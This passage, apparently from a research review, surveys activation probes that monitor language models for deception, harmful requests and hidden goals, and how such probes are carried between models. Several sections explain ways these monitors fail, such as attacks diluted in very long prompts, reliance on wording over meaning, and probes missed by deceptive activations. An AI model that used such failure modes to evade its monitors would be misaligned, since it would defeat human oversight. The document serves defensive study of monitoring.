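Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, layers, facts and tokens to see which choices matter most. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the layer 2.7% and the choice of facts 2.5%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%. The researchers conclude that the probes capture the intention to deceive rather than the content of the statement. But the instructions also define the label, so the result is equally consistent with probes that only recognize a kind of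 instruction. The percentages also depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor, and on Gemma they tried only three layers.

In one example from Natarajan and colleagues, the prompt cast the model as a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation, and a customer asked whether Boeing had known about software problems with the 737 MAX. The model answered truthfully. The default probe flagged the answer as deceptive, but a probe trained with instructions about overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the default probe may classify a true answer as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. Like Jayabahu's probe on rival trials, it seems to track what the situation demands instead of what is true.

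### Changes of topic and style

Some changes of context are too small to be a serious test. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe for lies in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The probe was trained on geography and perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history, and the reverse also worked. But each subject had only 12 facts, and all the lies followed the same template. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template.

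A change of style is harder for the probe. Kumar asked the Gemma 3 models to answer in eight styles, including pirate, poet, robot and formal academic. Averaged over the styles, the probe trained on plain answers scored 0.652 in the smallest model, 0.759 in the 4B model, 0.609 in the 12B model and 0.485 in the largest. Kumar's explanation is that larger models follow the style instruction more closely and so overwrite the cues the probe had learned.

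The remedy was to add answers in four of the styles to the training data. On the other four styles, the new probe averaged 0.983 in the largest model. Most of the rise from 0.485 came from reading a different layer, where a probe trained only on plain answers already scored 0.921 on the same four styles. Adding the styles raised the score by about 0.06, which is still useful because it reduces the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 8% to 2%.

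The choice of layer apparently mattered far more, but this was not visible in the scores on plain answers, which were close to perfect at both layers. Kumar acknowledges that the better probe may have learned only to recognize the instruction to lie through a wider range of styles.

### Wording in probes for harmful requests

Harmful requests are an easier target for probes than intent, because people can read a request and label it, but the probes can still learn the wrong thing. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate one set of harmful questions from one set of ordinary instructions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out examples from those two sets, but they detected between 0 and 43% of the requests in two new harmful sets, depending on the model and the training data.

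These low figures may exaggerate the loss. They are accuracies at a fixed threshold on sets that contain only harmful requests, so a uniform drop in the scores could produce them even if the probe still ranks harmful requests above harmless ones. Drifting baselines in the brain can affect neural decoders in the same way.

Further tests looked for the cues behind the high scores. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases scored 84 to 100% on the original sets, so telling those sets apart required no understanding of harm. The probes also flagged 40 to 80% of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

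In the third test, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each request but kept its form, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. In one dataset, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B classified 99.5% of the original requests as harmful, but only 20.6% of the harmless versions as harmless. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions, the probe classified 96.0% of them as harmless.

Wang and colleagues infer that the probe had learned the form of the requests. Its failure on the harmless versions is good evidence for this. Its recovery after rewording is weaker evidence, because these probes tend to call anything unfamiliar harmless. Ruling that out would require rewording the harmful requests too and checking whether the probe still caught them.

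When the researchers asked the models whether each request was harmful, the models answered correctly for at least 96.5% of the requests in every dataset. The models could therefore classify the requests correctly, even though a probe on their activations didn't.

In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026), of the security company Zenity, tested a remedy related to asking the model directly. Their system adds a short instruction after the user's message, telling the model to begin its reply by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe reads the activations at the end of this instruction. The software then discards the instruction, so the user gets the normal reply.

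They tested each probe on datasets left out of its training. On the nine that contained harmful inputs, the instruction raised the average AUROC by 0.038 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.032 for Gemma 4 12B and 0.006 for Qwen 3.5 9B, which had little room to improve. The gains were largest where the probe had been weak. On one of the datasets that Wang and colleagues had used, the AUROC for Llama rose from 0.81 to 0.91. Even the lower figure suggests that probes can keep much of their ability to rank inputs on a new dataset, though these probes were trained on a wider mix of data.

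Asking the model to classify the request as "A" or "B", without explaining the labels, helped about as much as asking for malicious or benign. So the benefit can't come from the model first working out whether the request is harmful and the probe reading the result. David and Fomin think the benefit comes from the request to classify, but that doesn't quite fit the results either, because an instruction to classify the message by length lowered the score for Llama by 0.016.

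### A change of language

A probe can still rank inputs well in a new language but give misleading probabilities. In *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict, before a model wrote anything, whether it would solve a math problem. A company could use such predictions to send each problem to the cheapest model likely to solve it.

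Researchers tested probes on 3,000 problems in English and nine translations, with eight versions of open models. In the other languages, probes trained in English still ranked problems usefully by the chance of success, but their probabilities no longer matched the actual success rate. For example, problems given an 80% chance of success might be solved only half the time. The probes can therefore still be used for ranking, but not in a system that weighs the chance of success against the cost, because that requires accurate probabilities.

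Spreading the same number of training examples over all ten languages reduced the average gap between predicted and actual success by 38 to 69%. Since the amount of data didn't change, the improvement came from its variety. Choosing models with these probes solved slightly more problems than always using the model with the highest average success, and it cost 13.0% less by the researchers' estimate.

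Poor transfer is hard to interpret when a probe also performs poorly in its own language. Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, trained probes in one model to distinguish correct from incorrect verb agreement in 17 languages. Transfer was worse between languages whose grammars differed more (r = −0.66). But in four of the five most distant languages (Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic), the probe did no better than guessing even in its own language.

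Without those four, the correlation weakened to −0.47, with an uncertainty range that included zero. Leaving them out also narrowed the range of distances, which by itself weakens a correlation, so we can't tell from the data how much of the decline is due to a failure of transfer.

Probes for some properties transfer well. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that probes that detect negation in a sentence transferred with high accuracy between most pairs of four languages. None of these experiments tested probes for deception, and Natarajan and colleagues tested their deception probes only in English.

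### Long prompts and probes in use

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Training on very long prompts takes a lot of computation, so the researchers trained most of the probes on short ones. They then tested the probes on prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens, in which a short harmful request came before, after or between large amounts of ordinary code.

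The simplest probe gives each token a score and averages the scores. Suppose a harmful passage has 200 tokens that score 10 each, and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 300 tokens, the average is about 6.3, so the probe flags it. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is about −0.998, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the passage. The activations for the harmful passage could be identical in both cases.

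Taking the highest score instead of the average prevents this dilution but causes false alarms. If one in a million short stretches of ordinary text scores as harmful, a prompt with 1,000 independent stretches has about a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and a prompt with 900,000 has a 59% chance. Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise that takes weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages.

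| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average over all tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Same probe, using the highest-scoring tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest average within a window (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Weighted average, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
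| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Changing how the probe combines its scores recovered nearly all the performance lost when the prompt length changed. Training on long prompts worked slightly better but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

The same change helped less with attacks that develop over several turns of a conversation. The simple average missed 63% of these and the selected probe missed 26%, although both were trained on similar conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%. The probe has to detect an intention that builds up gradually, and a ten-token window may not contain enough of it.

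The main argument for probes is their low cost. The selected probe had a weighted error of 2.6% over all the tests, against 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The researchers also combined the two by accepting the probe's answer when its score was very high or very low and sending the other requests to Flash. With 8% of requests going to Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either alone, though the uncertainty in these estimates is large. Google has since deployed probes of this kind in Gemini.

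A combined system can tolerate a probe that often gives uncertain scores, but it can't correct the probe's confident errors. If a long prompt dilutes an attack so much that the probe scores it like ordinary code, the request never reaches the second model. Developers still have to test the probe on the kinds of input it will receive, and that testing has to cover its most confident answers.

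## Carrying a probe from one AI model or checkpoint to another

Developers replace their language models every few months, and a probe built for the old model may not work on the new one. The probe often keeps working unchanged if the developers fine-tuned the old model, meaning that they continued training from its weights. If they trained the new model from scratch, the old probe is useless without a mapping between the two models.

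### Why a probe doesn't fit another model

A linear probe has one weight for each activation at a chosen layer. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 activations per token at every layer and Qwen2.5 14B has 5,120, so a probe for one has the wrong number of weights for the other. Models can also have different numbers of layers. The seven models in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) have between 16 and 36. If a probe was trained on layer 10 of a 16-layer model, it isn't obvious which layer to use in a 36-layer model.

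Two models with the same width and depth would still have different axes. Suppose that a model multiplies the activations x at one layer by a weight matrix W to get to the next. For any orthogonal matrix R,

(xR)(RᵀW) = xW

so a model with rotated activations and suitably adjusted weights gives exactly the same output. (Real models also apply nonlinear functions to single units, which rules out most rotations there, but swapping two units along with their weights still changes nothing.) Training starts from random weights, so chance decides which of these equivalent versions a model becomes. Pythia 1.4B and OLMo 1B, two small open models, both have 2,048 activations per layer, but the seventh activation in one has no particular relation to the seventh in the other. The same is true of features in two separately fitted SRMs.

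### Mapping one model's activations onto another's

The remedy is functional alignment, with text in place of a film. A researcher runs the same prompts through both models and records the activations for each prompt i, xᵢ in the new model and yᵢ in the old one. The researcher then looks for the matrix M that minimizes

Σᵢ ‖Mxᵢ − yᵢ‖²

To monitor the new model, the researcher multiplies its activations by M and gives the result to the old probe. The prompts need no labels. For a linear probe with weights w and constant b, the score is

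w·(Mx) + b = (Mᵀw)·x + b

The right-hand side is an ordinary linear probe on the new model, with weights Mᵀw. Mapping therefore finds weights for the new model without labels, but it can't do better than the best linear probe on that model.

Fitting M, the matrix that maps activations between the two models, takes fewer labels than training a new probe but more prompts. If both models have width 2,048, M has about 4.2 million entries to fit, while a new probe has only 2,049 parameters. As with brains, the prompts must also make the activations vary along the direction that the probe uses.

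Models often split the same text into different tokens, so the twelfth token in one model may not cover the same letters as the twelfth in another. Researchers usually avoid this by comparing a single vector per text. Sudakov and colleagues use the activations at the last token, and others average over all the tokens.

### Choosing the layers

Many earlier methods pair layers in advance. One common rule matches layers at the same relative depth, so layer 8 of 16 corresponds to layer 18 of 36. Another counts backwards from the last layer. Sudakov and colleagues' method, MATCHA, learns the correspondence from the prompts and can build each layer of the old model from several layers of the new one.

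For each layer of the old model, MATCHA learns a list of d numbers called a query. From the new model's activations at each layer, it computes another list of d numbers called a key. The dot product of a query and a key scores how much that new layer should contribute to that old one, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. With the queries as the rows of Q and the keys as the rows of K, the weights are

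α = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)

Each row of α gives the mix of the new model's layers used to reconstruct one layer of the old model, for example 50% layer 17, 30% layer 18 and 20% layer 19. A single matrix, shared by all layers, then converts the mix to the old model's axes, and a small neural network corrects the result. The mix can change from prompt to prompt because the keys depend on the activations.

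Sudakov and colleagues trained a map for each of the 42 ordered pairs of their seven models, using about 1,000 varied instructions. The maps matched each layer of the old model with a combination of neighboring layers from the new model, at roughly the same relative depth. When the researchers kept only the most important layer in each combination, the maps got much worse. This is weak evidence that several layers are necessary, because the maps had been trained to use them.

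A better test compares the learned recipes with a version of the method trained from the start with layers matched by relative depth. When the researchers mapped 300 new prompts into the old model's space, the nearest of the old model's own activations came from the same prompt for 69 to 76% of prompts with relative depth and 81 to 85% with learned recipes.

They then tried a probe that detects wrong answers to questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset. They trained it on one model's activations, mapped another model's activations into the first model's space and applied the probe unchanged. The table gives the average AUROC.

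| How layers were matched | Equal number of layers | New model has more layers | New model has fewer layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting back from the last layer | 0.647 | 0.634 | – |
| Same relative depth | 0.646 | 0.654 | 0.664 |
| Learned recipes | 0.683 | 0.658 | 0.693 |

The transferred probes ranked a wrong answer above a right one about two times in three, which is better than guessing but too unreliable for a monitor. Learned recipes improved the score by 0.03 to 0.04 in two of the groups but by only 0.004 in the other, which is less than the variation between training runs. The main results don't include the score of a probe trained directly on the new model, so they don't show how much accuracy the probes lost in the transfer.

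Another problem is that the researchers fit the map to reproduce the old model's activations, but the probe is supposed to detect the new model's mistakes. A perfect map would give the probe the old model's activations for each question, so the probe would predict whether the *old* model gets the question wrong. It would still score above 0.5 on the new model, because both models tend to miss the hard questions. But it would fail on the questions that only one of them can answer.

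### A probe for important reasoning steps

Mapping can lose a good deal of accuracy even when the fit looks excellent. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out a long chain of steps before answering a math problem. They labeled steps as important or removable by deleting steps from correct solutions and checking whether the model could still reach the right answer. They did this for GPT-OSS 20B, OLMo 3 7B and three sizes of a DeepSeek model, and trained a probe on each to predict the labels.

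The probes were right on 77 to 83% of steps from the model they were trained on, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then fitted a linear map between the next-to-last layers of each pair of models and applied the same probes to the mapped activations. Accuracy was 65 to 70% between the three DeepSeek models and 50 to 67% between models from different families. The probe trained on GPT-OSS did worst, at 50 to 55% on every other model.

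The new models' activations did contain the information. When one model read another's reasoning, a new probe trained on the reader's activations predicted the writer's labels about as well as a probe trained on the writer's own activations. This is like the brain studies in which an old decoder fails but a newly trained one succeeds.

Nikankin and colleagues offer two explanations. The models may represent importance in different ways, even though they agree on which steps are important. Or the linear map may fail to recover the part of the activations that the probe uses, although the mapped activations had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.98 with the real ones. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.)

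A cosine of 0.98 is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose that every activation vector is the sum of an average vector of length 10 and a deviation of length 1 at right angles to it, and only the deviation depends on the step. A useless map that always outputs the average would have a cosine similarity of

10/√(10² + 1²) ≈ 0.995

with the real activations, and the probe would give the same answer for every step. Nothing shows that this happened here, but subtracting the average before computing the similarity would have been a stricter check. Minimizing the squared error has a similar weakness. If the direction that a probe reads accounts for 0.1% of the variance, a map can ignore it and still fit the other 99.9%.

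A third reason for the loss may be that each probe was trained on its own model's reasoning but tested on reasoning written by another model. GPT-OSS writes in clipped sentences, while the DeepSeek models' reasoning is rambling and self-addressed. Even with a perfect map, the old probe would have been applied to text in an unfamiliar style. This could also explain why transfer worked better within the DeepSeek family, whose members write alike. Researchers could measure this effect without any mapping by applying each old probe to its own model while that model processes the other's reasoning.

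### Why agreement in geometry is weaker evidence than a working probe

Many comparisons of models don't use a probe. They measure whether two models agree on which texts are close together and which are far apart, as RSA does for brains. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) compared five small models from different organizations. Four are transformers, the design behind most language models. The fifth, Mamba, keeps a fixed-size running summary of the text as it processes it. The researchers wrote two sets of 200 short texts, computed the distances between texts in each model, and correlated these distances across models.

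Excluding computer code and foreign languages, which every model places far from everything else, the average correlation at the final layer was 0.64 on one set and 0.65 on the other. In the middle of the network it was 0.33 to 0.45. Shuffling the texts gave correlations near zero, so even the lower figures reflect real agreement. The correlation may be higher at the final layer partly because every model must predict the next word there. If so, the higher figures would be less relevant to carrying probes between models, because probes often read layers nearer the middle.

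Correlations like these mostly reflect the largest differences between texts, such as topic and style. Suppose that in each of two models, 99% of the variance in the distances between texts comes from topic and 1% comes from honesty. If the topic part is identical in both models and the honesty part is uncorrelated, the two sets of distances will have a correlation of 0.99, but a probe for honesty might not transfer.

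Gabriel and colleagues rotated all five models into a common space with generalized Procrustes analysis, which is closely related to hyperalignment. Position in this space seemed to predict whether Pythia would answer a question correctly. For about 90% of 48 questions, the nearest other question had the same outcome, compared with 50% after shuffling the outcomes. But Pythia had failed all 24 arithmetic questions and got 21 of the 24 factual ones right, so the kind of question explained nearly all of this result. Among the factual questions alone, the match was 83%, compared with 77% after shuffling, a difference that could easily be chance. With only three wrong answers in that group, a weak signal would have been hard to detect.

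Low agreement doesn't rule out transfer either, because a linear map can stretch some directions and shrink others. Pairs that included Mamba had the lowest nearest-neighbor agreement, but the best linear map between any two models connected Mamba with SmolLM2, a transformer. It matched 97% of the texts left out of the fitting to the right text among 32.

In the same study, a rotation was enough to align models at the final layer but not in the middle layers. At the final layer, rotating the models into a common space identified the right text among 32 in 91 to 93% of cases, compared with 82 to 85% for separate linear maps between pairs of models. In the middle layers, the common space was right in 26 to 40% of cases and the linear maps in 56 to 67%. A rotation can't change distances, so we would expect this pattern if the distances between representations are similar across models at the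 final layer but not in the middle.

How well the common space worked also depended on the texts used to fit it. After fitting on ordinary prose, it matched commands and lists correctly 90% of the time among ten candidates, but mathematical expressions only 30% of the time. Prose full of numbers reached 81%, so the difficulty lay in the notation. Adding code and foreign languages to the fitting texts raised accuracy on them from 45% to 84% and lowered accuracy on prose by only two points. Still pictures had a similar weakness when used to align brains, though varied text is much easier to collect than varied film.

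How well a learned mapping matches prompts between two models may be a poor guide to how well a probe will transfer. In tests by Sudakov and colleagues, the mappings matched prompts best (85%) when the new model had more layers than the old one, but the TriviaQA probe did worst in that group. This is weak evidence, because the groups contain different pairs of models. Testing the probe on labelled cases in the new model gives direct evidence of whether it works there.

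### Do models converge on the same representations?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that separately trained networks represent things in increasingly similar ways as they get larger. They argue that all these networks learn from data about the same world, and there may be only so many good ways to model it. Sudakov and colleagues start from a similar view, that models appear to differ in their coordinates and in the depth at which information emerges, rather than in what they encode. If so, carrying probes between models should become easier as models improve.

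The final-layer agreement between Mamba and the transformers fits the hypothesis, since such different designs were less likely to end up alike. The finding that five reasoning models all encode which steps are important also fits it.

However, models can look alike because they process the same words, even if they haven't learned the same things about the world. Gabriel and colleagues first compared how the models arranged whole categories of text, such as questions and emotional statements, and found an average correlation of 0.81. But random groups of the same texts gave 0.63, which the researchers attribute to shallow features the models share, such as sensitivity to the length and rarity of words. Only about 95% of the random groupings gave a lower correlation than the real categories, so the researchers dropped this result and compared individual texts instead.

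Another objection is that two models can contain the same information but encode it differently. The experiment on reasoning steps is the clearest example, because probes trained from scratch worked in every model, while probes mapped from one model to another lost much of their accuracy. A weak form of the hypothesis, in which good models come to encode the same facts, would imply only that someone with labels can train a new probe.

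The evidence also comes from small models. The five models in the common space have between one and two billion parameters, and the researchers say they can't test the effect of scale. The largest model in the TriviaQA experiment has eight billion. Outsiders can't run such tests on leading commercial models because they can't access the activations.

The argument from a common world is weakest for goals. Lies appear throughout the training text, so different models may well represent the *topic* of deception similarly. But whether a model itself intends to deceive depends on its own training, and the argument does not imply that two models encode their own intentions alike.

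### Checkpoints of the same model

A fine-tuned model has the same layers and widths as its parent and starts with the parent's weights. Its axes stay roughly the same unless training changes them, so a researcher can apply the old probe without any mapping. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested this with a probe for harmful requests. The probe was trained on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests contain the same alarming words, such as "kill" in requests about killing a computer process and killing a person.

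Tsatsos trained probes on four base models, which had learned only to predict text, and applied them to two descendants of each, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model from DeepSeek. DeepSeek distilled the reasoning model by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with its larger R1 model. The table gives the AUROC on kinds of prompt the probes weren't trained on.

| Base model | Base probe on base model | Base probe on reasoning model | Reasoning model's own probe | Base probe on chat model | Chat model's own probe |
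|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The old probes did about as well on the descendants as on the base models, and sometimes better. But the descendants were slightly easier to decode, so comparing old and new probes on the same descendant is a better measure of the loss from reusing a probe. The new probe did better in all eight cases, by a small margin of 0.006 to 0.033.

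Fine-tuning did change the activations. Tsatsos computed the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one and found that it had turned by 30 to 35 degrees in the reasoning models and by 17 to 34 degrees in the chat models. Directions unrelated to safety, such as the one from short prompts to long ones, turned by similar amounts.

A turn of this size does less damage than one might expect. Suppose the safe and unsafe prompts form two equal round clouds whose centers are a distance D apart, with a standard deviation of σ in every direction. A probe that reads along the line between the centers sees a separation of D/σ. If the line turns by an angle θ and the probe doesn't, the probe sees

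(D/σ) cos θ

The AUROC is Φ(s/√2), where s is the separation along the probe's direction and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. At an angle θ of 30 degrees, cos θ is 0.87, and an AUROC that would otherwise be 0.93 falls to 0.90. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions are nearly always within about three degrees of perpendicular, so directions 35 degrees apart are still closely related.

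On the reasoning models, the old probes achieved 88 to 98% of the new probes' separation, more than the 82 to 86% that would be expected from the angles. Part of the turn was probably at right angles to the probe's weights, where it doesn't affect the score. The size of the turn also didn't predict how much the AUROC changed, so measuring an angle can't replace testing the probe.

Thresholds were less stable than rankings. Tsatsos also tested the probes on other benchmarks, including more than 1,300 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42% of these as unsafe on the base models and 38 to 68% on the reasoning models. The AUROC changed by no more than 0.042 on the same material. A general rise in the scores would produce this pattern, as drifting baselines do in brain decoding. Anyone who reuses a probe should therefore set its threshold again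 on the new model.

These tests also gave the chat models plain prompts, without the special formatting that normally surrounds messages, so the results may not hold when people use these models in practice.

Other results are mostly similar. Aryan Shrivastava and Ari Holtzman (2025, cited by Tsatsos) found that probes trained on base models often worked on the chat versions. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), a probe for harmful prompts scored 0.824 to 0.942 after fine-tuning on a few examples, though a classifier given only the words scored 0.813.

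In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic ran the test that comes closest to reading a hidden goal. They studied models trained to behave normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt, and then to cause harm. They subtracted the activations on one prompt from those on a contrasting prompt and used the resulting direction to detect the trigger. According to Tsatsos, such directions worked across models with different hidden goals only if the models shared a base model.

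Tsatsos's review of earlier work also includes failures. One method represents a model's activations as combinations of features from a learned dictionary. A dictionary learned from the base version of Mistral 7B worked almost perfectly on the chat version, but one learned from the base version of an early Gemma model reconstructed the chat version's activations poorly. A 2026 study found that how a model computes a refusal depends on how its developers trained it after the base stage, and that some training methods produce a distinct mechanism.

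That last finding matters most for probes that read goals, because developers fine-tune models largely to change how they behave and what they pursue. A fine-tuned model inherits axes from its base model, so a probe trained on the base model keeps working as long as fine-tuning leaves the property it reads mostly unchanged. If a goal first appears during fine-tuning, the base model supplies no examples of it, and a probe trained on the base model can detect the goal only if it resembles something the base model already represented.

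### Easier and harder than reading brains

Several of the main problems in decoding brain activity hardly exist in AI models. Hyperalignment needed each person to watch about 85 minutes of film, while a researcher can run thousands of prompts through a model overnight. Two models being compared receive exactly the same text, whereas people watching the same film may get bored or look away. Running a prompt again gives the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences, so there is no noise to average out. Software can also record the activation of every unit.

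These advantages make failures more informative. When the probes for reasoning steps failed in a new model, the cause had to be the models, the map, the probe or the text, rather than a noisy recording.

Researchers can also train a goal into a copy of a model and check whether a probe finds it, as MacDiarmid and colleagues did with harmful behavior. Nobody can run this test on a person. However, a goal that researchers install on purpose may be easier to detect than one that arises unintentionally.

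Brains are easier to align than unrelated models in one respect, which is that anatomy provides a starting point. Two people's visual areas lie in roughly the same place. The only comparable guide between unrelated models is the order of their layers, which allows layers to be matched by relative depth. Nothing similar guides the matching of units within a layer. A parent checkpoint and its descendant match more closely than any two brains, since each unit in the parent has an exact counterpart in the descendant.

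Unlimited prompts don't help if none of them evokes the state the probe is meant to detect. The 1,000 instructions behind the TriviaQA result are ordinary requests for advice, facts and stories. If neither model is deceptive when answering them, activations may barely vary along the deception direction, and the map could then match it to almost any direction in the other model.

An even harder problem is that there are no verified labels for a model's goals. In a brain experiment, the researcher knows whether the screen showed a face or a house, and can ask people how a taste made them feel. A model can also describe its goals, but the probe is supposed to check whether that description is deceptive. A probe from an older model doesn't solve this, because its own labels came from telling models to pretend or from installing goals in them.

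As with brains, mapping assumes that the same input puts both models in corresponding states, which is a riskier assumption for goals than for facts. Suppose the old model answers questions about its own safety honestly and the new one lies. If the data used to fit the map include such questions, the map learns to match the new model's deceptive activations to the old model's honest ones, and the old probe may then miss the deception. Leaving these questions out may mean that the data don't determine how to map the deceptive activations, which are the ones the probe most needs to detect.

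A researcher could avoid this problem by using prompts on which both models are known to deceive, such as instructions to lie. But a researcher who knows when the new model is deceptive could train a new probe on that model directly.
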